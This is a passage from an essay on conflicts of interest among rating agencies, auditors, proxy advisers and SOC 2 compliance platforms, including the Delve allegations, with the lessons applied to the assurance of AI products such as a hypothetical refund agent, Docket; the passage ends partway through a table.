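Agencies answer that no single fee is worth their good name. A Bear Stearns analyst reported in 2007 that S&P called reputation "more important than revenues". The argument has a simple form. Let G be the extra income an agency would gain by softening its grades, p the chance that investors find out, and V the value today of the future profits that it would then lose. The agency stays strict as long as

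G < p × V.

Suppose a rating agency could win $50 million in fees by softening its ratings, with a 10 percent chance of being exposed and losing future profits worth $800 million. The expected loss is $80 million, so a purely selfish agency would stay strict. But each of these numbers can change, and economists have modeled how they do.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) found that reputation is enough to discipline an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. In the example, a rush of complex deals might raise the gain from softening to $100 million. If the agency expected the rush to be brief, its future profits would hardly grow, and softening would be profitable. CDOs and mortgage securities saw such a rush before 2008.

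Exposure also becomes less likely in good times, when even weak borrowers repay. If p falls to 5 percent, the expected loss drops to $40 million and softening the rating becomes profitable again. Bolton and colleagues find that agencies inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and a failure that would damage the agency is less likely. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, the value of a reputation also varies with the economy, through fees, default rates and competition for skilled analysts.

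A new competitor can also lower V. If a rival takes half of the agency's future profits, exposure would cost it only $400 million, and the expected loss would again be $40 million. But competition could also give an agency more reason to protect its reputation, since an agency with no rivals has little to fear when its clients can't leave. Theory alone can't show which effect is stronger, so economists have tried to settle the question with data.

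### S&P's switch in 1974

S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers four years after Moody's did, which let researchers compare their ratings before and after S&P's change. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 that both agencies had rated. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower grades than Moody's. After it switched in July 1974, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a change in the economy or in the borrowers would not explain why the gap closed.

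Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise averaged only about a fifth of a rating category and lowered the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer of a typical bond $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P gave higher grades only to bonds that probably brought it larger fees or that came from weaker borrowers, where a conflict of interest should have the most effect.

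The higher grades may still be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers both agencies' switches and attributes the same rise to better information. When the agency that charged issuers gave the higher rating, the borrower tended to earn higher profits later. Agencies also predicted default more accurately and sooner after they started charging issuers, compared with agencies that still charged investors. The paper suggests that a contract with the issuer gives the agency facts the public doesn't have.

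Both findings could be true, because an agency might learn more from a paying client and also give its best clients the benefit of the doubt. Better information should lower some grades as well as raise others, unless issuers share mainly good news. It is also hard to see why better information would raise grades only for bonds with large fees or weak issuers. But favoritism alone does not easily explain the gain in predicting defaults. AI assurance involves the same trade-off, since an assessor hired by Harrow will probably see more of Docket than an uninvited one.

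### Fitch's entry and the price of competition

For most of the twentieth century Moody's and S&P dominated the business. Fitch, an old but much smaller agency, grew quickly from the late 1990s, partly by buying other agencies. Its share of the ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test whether Moody's and S&P changed their grades where Fitch became a serious rival.

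They found that when Fitch's share was one standard deviation (about 14 percentage points) higher, the average firm's rating was 0.19 of a notch higher. A notch is one step, such as A− to A, so this is equivalent to raising about one firm in five by a full notch. Comparing each firm with itself over time, and allowing for changes in its accounts, reduced the estimate to about one firm in nine. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

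Ratings also became worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones, which matters more for rigor than the general rise in ratings. In one estimate, firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms in industries where Fitch was weak, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch was strong. Ratings also explained less of the difference in bond yields.

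Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation in this market. Moody's and S&P publish ratings for almost every public corporate bond in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay. An issuer can add a Fitch rating but can't suppress the other two. Becker and Milbourn also checked whether Fitch had grown in industries where defaults were harder to predict, but accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch had grown. They conclude that competition most likely reduced the profits that made a good reputation worth protecting.

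Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, repeated Becker and Milbourn's analysis with a different correction for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn also cite work finding that S&P made insurance company ratings more informative when it began competing with the single established agency. So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that competition lowers rigor, but it also gives no reason to expect that having more AI assessors will make assessments more rigorous.

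### Adjustments beyond the model

The most direct evidence of lenient judgment comes from the CDOs, because Griffin and Tang could compare the output of an agency's model with what the agency then published. Their data came from one of the three large agencies and covered 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. The main findings are in the published paper, but the figures below are from the 2009 draft.

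The researchers first built a simple simulation, which agreed closely with the agency's model (a correlation of 0.82), so the model was fairly standard. But the share of each deal that the agency rated AAA had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share its model supported. In 84 percent of deals the agency allowed more AAA debt than its model did, and the average addition was 12.1 percent of the deal.

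The additions were largest where the model was least favorable. In the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, the model allowed 42.6 percent and the agency added 26.8 percentage points, for a total of 69.4 percent. In the most favored fifth, the agency added almost nothing and the AAA tranche came to 85.3 percent. Griffin and Tang tested reasons that could justify departing from the model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, and these did not explain the pattern. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades by July 2009, though they should have held up at least as well as the others if the adjustments had reflected real knowledge.

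The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Of the AAA tranches in deals that closed before April 2007, only 1.4 percent met its stated AAA standard for default risk, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that without either kind of leniency, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and the 916 deals would have been worth about $86 billion less.

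S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that the firm had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accept that the commission found only a few embarrassing emails among the more than two million it went through. In the best known, an analyst said of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". An agency committee assessed each deal separately, and many of the adjustments may have looked defensible in the file. Researchers saw the pattern only when they compared hundreds of deals with the model.

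The CDO data compare an agency with its own model, so they cannot show what an agency paid by investors would have done. They also do not show on their own that the agency was competing for clients, but *Rating Shopping or Catering?* offers evidence of such competition. Tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches with a single AAA. If issuers were merely shopping among honest agencies, the tranches with two AAA grades should have been safer, because a single AAA may mean that the other agency refused. Agencies also made upward adjustments when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Both facts suggest that the agencies were relaxing their standards to match each other, which the paper calls catering.

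### Private ratings and investors who like high grades

Issuers still pay for most credit ratings. Going back to having investors pay would not remove every conflict, because investors do not always want accuracy. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors paid, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer can hold less capital against a bond with a better grade. Between two bonds with the same grade, it would prefer the riskier one that pays more interest, so it benefits from an agency that keeps that bond's grade high.

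In 2025 and 2026 that problem became a worry in private credit, the loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Agencies often rate this debt by private letter, which only the borrower's side and the investors holding the debt can read. Insurers have bought a lot of this debt. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, warned that smaller agencies competing for this work may have a commercial reason to grade generously.

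Private credit lacks most of the checks that exist for corporate bonds. Rival agencies can't publish unsolicited ratings because they don't have the borrower's accounts. The loans trade little, so researchers can't compare ratings with market yields as Becker and Milbourn did. If a borrower asked three agencies for ratings and used only one, outsiders would not see even that one. An insurer that relies on the rating also benefits if it is generous, at least until the borrower defaults.

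Some AI products resemble corporate bonds in this respect, and others resemble CDOs. Anyone can question a public chatbot, so an outside tester can publish an unsolicited assessment, as Moody's and S&P do with corporate bonds. An agent like Docket runs inside other companies' systems, and an assessor can examine its logs and instructions only with Harrow's consent. For such products the assessed company controls both the fee and the evidence, as the issuer of a CDO does. It can also switch assessors after a bad first result, and no rule requires the first assessor to disclose that result.

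### No default settles an AI score

Feedback on credit ratings is slow because agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature. A single default also proves little, since a rating expresses a probability. But defaults are recorded and agencies use a common scale, so economists can compare ratings with outcomes across many firms. Becker and Milbourn used about 18,700 yearly observations of firms, of which about 1 percent ended in default three years later. Those fewer than 200 defaults were enough to show that ratings predicted default less well in some industries than in others.

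AI scores have no such record to check against. Docket's certificate allows up to 2 percent of refund decisions to be wrong, so one wrongly refused refund is consistent with it. To show that the verdict was wrong, someone would need a large sample of Docket's decisions, the correct answer to each, and proof that Harrow had not changed the product since the test. Harrow holds the decisions, and once it replaces the language model, even a careful study would cover a different product. Each assessor may also work out its criteria with the client, so nobody can pool Docket's results with those of other certified agents as economists pool bonds.

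In the reputation argument, this lowers p, the chance that leniency comes to light, for strict and lenient assessors alike. An assessor's reputation will then depend more on its size, its client list and the look of its reports, none of which measures rigor. An insurance claim is the closest equivalent to a default, because an insurer has to decide whether the product caused a loss and how much to pay. But a shopper denied a $40 refund will rarely lead to a claim. Even a large claim would show only that the product failed once, and the insurer could settle it without asking whether a longer test would have found the fault.

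## When the assessor also sells the repair

Harrow can judge a repair no better than outsiders can judge a verdict. Suppose its assessor says that Docket needs a $60,000 filtering system, Harrow buys it, and Docket behaves well afterwards. Harrow still can't tell whether rewording two instructions would have worked just as well. Economists call such a service a credence good, one whose buyers can't tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it. The idea goes back to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Most goods are easier to judge. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before buying, and wine, which a drinker can judge after opening the bottle.

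### The mechanic who diagnoses and fixes

The standard example is a car that won't start. The mechanic can tell whether it needs oil or a new engine, but the owner can't. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways to exploit this. A mechanic who overtreats fits a new engine when oil would do. One who overcharges adds oil and bills for an engine. One who undertreats adds oil when the car needs an engine, which is the only case the owner is sure to notice, because the car still won't start. Asking for the old part back makes overcharging harder, but an owner who doesn't know engines still can't tell whether the part was broken.

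Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite two old studies. In one, from Switzerland, ordinary patients were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. The other, a survey for the US Department of Transportation, estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

Unlike the car, an undertreated Docket keeps running, and a wrongly refused refund looks like a correctly refused one. Harrow pays for a repair it didn't need, while the furniture retailer and its customers bear the losses from one that didn't work.

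In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, even experts who would lie for profit tell the truth if they earn the same profit whatever they recommend. Suppose a small repair to Docket costs the assessor $5,000 to carry out and a large one costs $40,000. If the assessor charges $8,000 and $60,000, it makes $3,000 on the small repair and $20,000 on the large one, so it will be tempted to recommend the large one every time. If it charges $8,000 and $43,000, it makes $3,000 either way and has no reason to lie. Customers who know the costs can work this out from the prices, and they will avoid an assessor that charges the first set.

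The result depends on the strong assumptions that customers know the expert's costs, have similar needs, can verify which repair they got, and are tied to the expert once the diagnosis is done. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that, strictly speaking, customers are never alike in practice. An assessor has a further problem, because Docket may need no repair at all. To be indifferent between verdicts, the assessor would have to earn as much from a clean verdict as from a repair contract. An assessor that sells no repairs already comes close to this, since its only extra income from a failure is the fee for a retest.

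### Three distortions

An assessor that sells repairs can go wrong in three ways, and each leaves different evidence.

An assessor that also sells repairs may overstate faults to sell more of them, or recommend its monitoring product when changing an instruction would be enough. If this were happening, companies would fail more often, or buy bigger repairs, when the assessor had something to sell them.

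An assessor may pass a client to keep its consulting fees. Suppose the assessor makes $5,000 a year from testing Docket and $30,000 a year from a monitoring contract with Harrow, and a failed renewal would add 20 percentage points to the chance that Harrow leaves. Failing the renewal would then cost the assessor an expected $7,000 a year, compared with $1,000 if it only did the testing. A sign of this conflict would be that consulting clients pass more often than similar companies and do worse later.

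The third distortion is self-review at the retest, which can happen even if no future contract is at stake. To fail the repaired Docket, the assessor would have to admit that its own repair didn't work, and perhaps return the fee. Its staff may also overlook the same attack in the retest that they overlooked in the repair. If they stopped Docket from leaking addresses by making it ask for an order number, they may test it only with impostors who lack one, and never with an impostor who has a stolen number.

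Credit rating agencies ran into the self-review problem when they began to sell advance opinions, which told a company what grade it would have after, for example, a merger. In 2001 Robin Monro-Davies, then the chief executive of Fitch, said that Fitch had considered the service and seen the conflict, because if an agency guarantees a top grade, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards". Fitch began to offer a similar service the following year. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) worried that an agency would feel bound by a grade it had already promised.

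### Indian rating agencies that also sold advice

The best evidence on consulting fees comes from India. In 2010 its securities regulator ordered rating agencies to publish what share of each rated company's payments was for services other than ratings, such as risk management advice. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, matched these disclosures to the ratings of 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015. Of those companies, 473 bought other services from an agency that rated them.

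Companies that bought other services from a rating agency had ratings about three notches higher than others in the same industry, but this comparison is misleading because strong companies bought more of those services. Of AAA ratings, 31 percent went to a company that was also buying other services from the agency, against fewer than 1 percent of ratings below investment grade. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the grades that different agencies gave the same company in the same year, and allowed for some agencies being stricter than others. If a company paid one agency for advice and got only a rating from another, its financial health would affect both grades, so it wouldn't explain a difference between them.

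The agency that sold the advice graded about 0.3 notches higher, equivalent to raising three clients in ten by a full notch. Companies that paid more got higher grades, and payments from the year before seemed to matter at least as much as current ones. The median payment was small, at about $7,600 a year at the exchange rate of the time. Among companies that another agency had placed just below an important threshold, and whose agencies disagreed, the gap was about one notch. That gap is probably overstated, because picking companies by a low grade from an unpaid agency tends to make the paid agency look generous.

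Higher grades for consulting clients could be deserved. An agency that advises a company might learn good things about it, or its advice might make the company safer. In either case, the agency's consulting clients should default no more often than other companies with the same grade. But they defaulted more often, by about one percentage point a year when the average default rate was 3.8 percent. The gap was much larger among companies below investment grade, though that estimate is based on only a few dozen observations of consulting clients. Most consulting clients were rated AAA or AA, and no company with either grade defaulted, so the default result depends on a minority of the clients.

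This evidence is stronger than the evidence on issuer-pays, where higher grades sometimes came with better predictions of default. But Baghai and Becker can't tell whether the agencies favored good customers or the customers used the advice to learn how to satisfy the agencies' models. Either would harm relying parties. An AI assessor could cause the second problem unintentionally if the staff who repair Docket know which kinds of request the test contains and fix only those.

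All of this happened even though the agencies had firewalls, meaning internal rules and divisions intended to keep commercial staff from influencing analysts. The Indian agencies provided other services through dedicated subsidiaries, and CRISIL, the largest, had a written policy to protect analysts from the influence of its commercial relationships. AI Clear also relies on a firewall. The Indian data show that a measurable bias can remain even with both a firewall and a separate subsidiary, though they don't show how large the bias would have been without the firewalls.

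### Proxy advisers, whose verdicts investors buy

In India the rated company paid for both its grade and the advice. Proxy advisers tell pension funds and other large shareholders how to vote at company meetings. Investors pay for these recommendations, so the effect of selling advice to companies is easier to isolate. The biggest proxy adviser is ISS, and its main rival is Glass Lewis. ISS also sells consulting to companies whose proposals it judges.

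Li (2016), in *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, found that ISS became tougher on its likely consulting clients when a rival, Glass Lewis, began to cover them. If ISS had already judged clients as strictly as other companies, its recommendations should have changed about equally for both groups. The effect was clearest for executive pay and governance proposals. It was weaker for routine director elections, where the published guidelines leave less to judgment, but it reappeared for first-time candidates and at companies that were performing badly.

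Li also compared proposals that narrowly passed after a possibly biased ISS recommendation with others that narrowly failed. The companies whose proposals passed did slightly worse afterwards, and their executives received more abnormal pay. This suggests that lenient recommendations cost shareholders money, although the effect on performance was marginal.

One weakness of the study is that Li had to infer who ISS's clients were, using large companies as a stand-in. Another is that Glass Lewis chose which companies to cover and tended to pick those where investors already disagreed with ISS, so some of the toughening might have happened anyway. Li doubts that ISS's better knowledge of its clients explains the result, because that knowledge would not disappear when a competitor appeared.

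Competition made proxy advisers more rigorous, whereas Fitch's growth seems to have made corporate bond ratings less so. The likely reason is that investors choose their proxy adviser and lose money by staying with a lenient one, while bond issuers choose their rating agency and leave strict ones. Competition did not fully solve the problem at ISS, however, because some institutions have a legal duty to vote in their clients' interest and feel safer using the best-known adviser in case they are sued.

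Li's result does not predict a bias in SecureAuth's scores, because ISS sells to the companies it judges and SecureAuth sells to the companies that read its scores. None of these studies measures whether an assessor invents faults to sell repairs. The evidence for that comes mostly from garages and doctors.

### Auditors' other fees

Accountants have argued about the same conflict since the 1970s, and the evidence is mixed. In November 2000 the SEC made public companies disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and other services. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson studied the first disclosures, from February to June 2001, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, more than 95 percent of the 3,074 companies in their sample bought other services from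 their auditor. Those services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor. The SEC had written its rules believing that only about a quarter of audit clients bought them.

Frankel and colleagues looked for signs that auditors let managers make their accounts look better. One sign is a profit that exactly meets analysts' forecast or beats it by a cent, since a manager who is slightly short can often find the missing cent by adjusting an estimate. A typical company was 8 percent more likely to report such a profit if the share of its fees that went to services other than the audit was in the highest quarter rather than the lowest. Heavy buyers of these other services also had larger unexplained accounting adjustments. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed fewer of these signs. Fees for other services made no difference to whether companies reported slightly higher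 profits than the year before, which was another test.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied a different outcome, the going-concern opinion, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. They found no significant link between the auditor's non-audit, audit or total fees and its readiness to give that warning.

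The two findings may both be right, because they concern different decisions. If a company collapses without a warning, investors notice, newspapers ask who the auditor was, and lawyers sue. A generous estimate that adds one cent of profit is very unlikely to be exposed. An auditor protecting its reputation might therefore be strict about warnings and relaxed about estimates. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* points out another possible explanation, that going-concern opinions and similar measures may be too weak to reveal an effect that exists.

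Because a company has one auditor, Frankel and colleagues had to compare different companies, and ambitious managers may both hire more consultants and stretch their accounts further. The Indian study avoids this problem, so it is stronger evidence that the money itself matters. An AI assessor makes many more one-cent decisions, such as whether to count a clumsy answer as a failure, than going-concern decisions.

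### The case for letting one firm do both

The firm that tested Docket knows more about the system's faults than anyone else, and Harrow has already paid for that knowledge. A new repairer would have to learn the system from the beginning. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call the saving from using the same firm an economy of scope between diagnosis and treatment, and note that it varies by trade. A surgeon who has opened a patient up to look should usually go on to operate, but a doctor who has written a prescription saves little by also selling the pills, which is why many countries keep doctors and pharmacies apart.

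Knowledge gained from advising a client may also improve the assessment. For example, an auditor that helped install a client's computer system may audit that system better. Karen Nelson, one of the three researchers on the American fee study, told MIT Sloan Management Review that "we can't rule that out", although on average the benefits seemed smaller than the harm.

How much a split costs can be estimated. Suppose 30 percent of assessed companies need the large repair, and an outside repairer must spend $20,000 learning the system before it starts one. The split then costs an average of 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000 per company. If the assessor sold the repairs itself, it might push the $60,000 repair on some of the 70 percent that need only the $8,000 one. Let x be the share of them that it oversells. The average cost per company is

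0.7 × x × $52,000 = $36,400x,

which exceeds $6,000 once x is above about 16 percent. If the assessor would oversell to more than one in six of those companies, they save money by paying for the split. This counts only what the assessed companies pay and leaves out the harm that a lenient retest does to relying parties.

Some AI repairs, such as retraining a model on the failures a tester found, may need the tester's tools and data. Others, such as adding a filter or rewording instructions, need little more than a good list of failed requests, which the assessor can hand over. The saving from having one firm do both jobs also shrinks when the assessor writes a full report and gives the repairer access to the test results. A shortage of skilled testers is a better argument for letting one firm do both. If only a few firms can test agents well, a ban on doing both may force each of them to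 choose one business, and some will choose repairs.

### Rules that keep the two jobs apart

Governments and standards bodies have mostly decided that the split is worth its cost, though they draw the line in different places.

**US auditors.** Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, bars an accounting firm from selling certain services to a public company while auditing it. These include bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal audit and management work. Other services, such as tax advice, remain legal if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. A firm may still sell the banned services to companies it doesn't audit. The ban covers only audits of public companies' accounts, so it doesn't apply to an assessor testing Docket. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings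 and conflicts of interest*, this part of the act seems to be working.

**US rating agencies.** An SEC rule from 2009, Rule 17g-5(c)(5), forbids an agency to rate its own work or an affiliate's, such as a structured product it helped to design. This addresses self-review but not the other two distortions, because an agency may still sell a client risk software or general advice. The rule also doesn't fully separate feedback from advice, since an agency that tells a bank which assumption hurt its deal's rating has told the bank what to change. The SEC knew this when it wrote the rule, but decided that stopping the conversation would make ratings more opaque. Harrow's assessor faces the same difficulty, because a useful failure report also shows much of what needs repair.

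ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems, bars a certification body, and any entity under its control, from offering any management system consultancy. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds stricter terms for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. These firms may not advise those clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not recommend specific solutions. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if the work is called an "inspection" or "assessment".

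A certifier may still teach public courses that use only generic material, check whether a client is ready for its audit, and point out opportunities for improvement during the audit. A skilled auditor can give a good deal of advice by pointing out such opportunities. A larger gap is that ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, so the ban does not reach a firm that tests one product against AIUC-1 or its own criteria. For example, Schellman offered "certification guidance" in its announcement about AIUC-1. That could mean explaining the procedure, which ISO/IEC 42006 would allow, or advising a client on how to pass, which it would forbid for an ISO/IEC 42001 client.

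**Notified bodies under the EU AI Act.** A notified body is an assessor that an EU country has designated to check high-risk AI systems. Article 31 requires it to be independent of the system's provider and the provider's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessing staff may not help design, develop or market high-risk systems, or do other work that threatens their independence, which explicitly includes consultancy. These rules are broadly worded but apply to few products. For most of the stand-alone uses that the act lists as high-risk, providers may check their own systems, and a refund agent like Docket would probably not count as high-risk.

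ESG ratings grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. An EU regulation that has applied since July 2026 bars firms that issue these ratings from also selling consulting to investors or companies. The restriction applies to the legal entity, so a sister company in the same group can still sell the advice, and the group's shareholders still profit from it.

### Ban, separate company, firewall or disclosure

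These rules use four kinds of remedy, which differ in where the repair money ends up.

| Remedy | Who still profits from the advice | Main leak | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody at the assessor, if the ban covers the whole business; otherwise, the assessor profits from companies it doesn't assess | Referral deals and "feedback" that works as advice | ISO/IEC 17021-1; Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Separate legal entity | The same owners | Pressure from the parent company | EU rules on ESG ratings |
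| Internal firewall | The same company | Managers who oversee both sides; staff who know who the clients are | CRISIL's policy |
| Disclosure | The assessor, as before | Readers who ignore it | India's 2010 rule |

When a ban on selling repairs covers only the companies a firm assesses, two firms can assess each other's repair clients, with neither wanting to embarrass the other. The flat ban in ISO/IEC 17021-1 is harder to get around this way, because a certification body has no consulting clients to swap. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter takes a position between the two, since it would let an evaluator do minor but not significant business with an AI company.

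Separate companies and firewalls restrict what the assessor's staff know and who gives them orders. They can help prevent self-review if different people do the repair and the retest. They do much less to address the conflict over fees, because the owner who sets the assessor's budget and appoints its managers still gains when the client is happy. Firewalls can also fail. In SEC testimony from 2002, an executive at a large financial company described rating analysts who were themselves soliciting business for other services.

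Disclosure may be the weakest remedy for a single relying party, since the furniture retailer can't do much with the news that Harrow paid its assessor $30,000 for monitoring. But disclosure made it possible to measure the bias in India and to study it among American auditors, and Baghai and Becker think it may already have reduced the bias in the years they studied. They recommend disclosure for rating agencies, and suggest in VoxEU's *Possible bias in ratings when rating agencies perform consulting services* that the rules on auditors' fees could serve as a template. No similar rule covers AI assurance. If an assessor had to publish its repair income from each company next to that company's verdicts, researchers could check within a few years whether its repair clients pass more often.

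All four remedies target the assessor, so they do less to constrain a software company that prepares a client's evidence and recommends an auditor but never signs a verdict. Some compliance platforms play this role for SOC 2 reports.

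## SOC 2 reports and the Delve case

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls a technology supplier uses to protect its customers' data. It covers security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The furniture retailer would probably ask Harrow for one because Docket handles shoppers' names, addresses and orders, but the report would not measure how many refunds Docket gets wrong. SOC 2 is useful for judging AI assurance because the AICPA now combines it with AIUC-1, and software companies already prepare SOC 2 clients, bring in their assessors and publish the results.

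Only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) may sign a SOC 2 report. According to SOC2Auditors, a website on checking auditors' credentials, the firm needs a state CPA license and must be enrolled in peer review, a program in which accountants check one another's work. It must follow the AICPA's standards but does not have to be a member.

A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often between three and twelve months. Suppose Harrow has a rule that staff who leave lose their access within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the rule and a process for applying it exist. For a Type II report, the auditor also samples the people who left during the period and checks when each lost access.

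Harrow's managers and the auditor have to write separate parts of the report. The managers describe the system, list its controls and sign a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor writes the opinion, the tests and the results of each test. If somebody else writes the auditor's parts, the retailer is relying on an opinion that the auditor signed without doing independent work.

### Why buyers demand a report they seldom read

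Clarence Chio runs Coverbase, which sells software for checking suppliers. Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) describes purchasing departments that require a SOC 2 report and move on once it arrives. A missing report can block a sale, but a weak one usually doesn't, so suppliers have good reason to look for the quickest and cheapest. These reports are also long and technical, and the person who asked for one may only need to record that it exists.

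Buyers have few reports to compare. A SOC 2 report is meant for a limited group of readers who understand the supplier's system, so companies usually share it privately. The retailer would see Harrow's report but not the reports the same auditor wrote for other clients.

### How compliance platforms changed the work

Companies used to send their auditor dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. A compliance platform now connects to the client's systems and collects much of this evidence automatically. It also supplies template policies, suggests fixes, introduces an auditor and hosts a trust page, which publicly lists the client's certificates and security controls. Dozens of vendors now sell these platforms, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026). One of them, Vanta, reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue in April 2026,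 Fortune reported.

Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, accepts that the tools can make examinations better as well as faster. Software that reads every employee's access settings is more thorough than an auditor who looks at ten screenshots. But each service also gives the platform a way to influence the auditor's opinion.

| Step | What the platform does | How independence can fail |
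|---|---|---|
| Preparing the client | Supplies policies and suggests fixes | The client adopts descriptions of controls it doesn't have |
| Gathering evidence | Collects settings and records | The auditor trusts the platform's selection, or must pay the platform to see the evidence |
| Finding an auditor | Refers clients to a network of audit firms | The auditor depends on the platform for new clients |
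| Selling the audit | Bundles the examination into a package with a deadline | The platform's price and timetable limit how much testing the auditor can do |
| Drafting the report | Fills in a template | The auditor signs tests and conclusions that somebody else wrote |
| Publishing the result | Hosts the trust page | The page lists controls that no auditor tested |

Most platforms are not CPA firms and cannot sign reports, so they need auditors who will. Referrals put the most pressure on these auditors. Suppose an audit firm earns $2,000 from each examination and a platform sends it 200 clients a year. If Harrow had found the firm itself, a critical report might cost the firm Harrow's $2,000. But if the platform promises its customers fast, clean reports, an auditor who often finds problems could lose all 200 referrals, worth $400,000 a year. The auditor therefore depends on the platform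 rather than on any one client, even though the platform may never pay it anything.

### Thoropass and its in-house auditor

Thoropass sells compliance software and has an in-house audit firm, Thoropass Assurance. In December 2025 it announced that the audit firm had passed AICPA peer review, and presented this as confirmation of the firm's accuracy, independence and reliability. Leith Khanafseh, the managing partner, contrasted the firm with low-cost auditors and "SOC-in-a-box" platforms that he said treat the audit as a box to check.

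An in-house auditor has some advantages. Thoropass can't blame an outside partner for a careless report, and a report that embarrassed its auditor would also hurt its software business. An outside firm that gets nearly all its clients from one platform may be no more independent than an in-house auditor.

Passing peer review is good evidence that the reviewed audit files met professional standards, but much weaker evidence that the wish to keep a software subscription didn't affect the auditor's judgment. According to the AICPA, peer review covers accounting and auditing work but not consulting. Self-review is also a risk if the software suggests a control and the audit firm then tests it.

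### What DeepDelver alleged

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build Delve, a compliance platform that promised to make companies ready in days. The startup accelerator Y Combinator backed it, and in 2025 investors valued it at about $300 million.

In December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that anyone with the link could open a spreadsheet of their draft audit reports. DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), an analysis of the files, in March 2026. DeepDelver is a pseudonym for people at client companies who compared their experiences. The accusers remain anonymous, but they also published the reports, so other people could check the counts.

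DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of the 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, in the section where a company describes its own system. Several accounts have since misreported this as 493 of 494 reports being nearly identical. The shared sentence is not strong evidence by itself, because clients of one platform may well start from the same template. DeepDelver's more serious allegation is that the tests and conclusions in the auditor's section were also identical, and that some drafts contained them before the client had supplied a description, a network diagram or a signature. If so, those conclusions were written before the auditor could have tested the system.

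Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II. In every one, the auditor's stated result was that a control for handling security incidents could not be tested because no incidents had occurred, and the same word was missing from the sentence each time. That result is less surprising than it sounds. If each company had a 1 percent chance of an incident during the period, independently of the others, the chance that none of them had one would be

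0.99^259 ≈ 0.07.

All 259 reports also recorded that no customer had left, which is much harder to believe. Even if each company had a 95 percent chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all of them did would be

0.95^259 ≈ 0.0000017,

or about one in 590,000. The customer result is therefore much better evidence of copying than the missing incidents.

DeepDelver also estimates that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients in the previous six months went to one of two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001, the international security standard. That estimate is less certain than the counts, because the leaked spreadsheet was titled "Ongoing Accorp audits" and can't show how many clients went elsewhere. DeepDelver alleges that both firms operate mainly from India behind US addresses and signed whatever Delve prepared. One draft had another firm's cover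 but Accorp's license number at the end of the auditor's opinion.

The low price might have worried a careful client. Delve first asked DeepDelver's company for $15,000 for SOC 2 alone, then accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which a specialist tries to break into the company's systems. Spending the whole $6,000 on the test would have paid for only $30 an hour and left nothing for either audit. DeepDelver says the test never took place.

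### What Delve denies and what neither side disputes

Delve rejected the accusations within days in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. In early April, Kaushik apologized to customers for the inconvenience in a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, and described the leak as a crime against the company.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | Not in dispute |
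|---|---|---|
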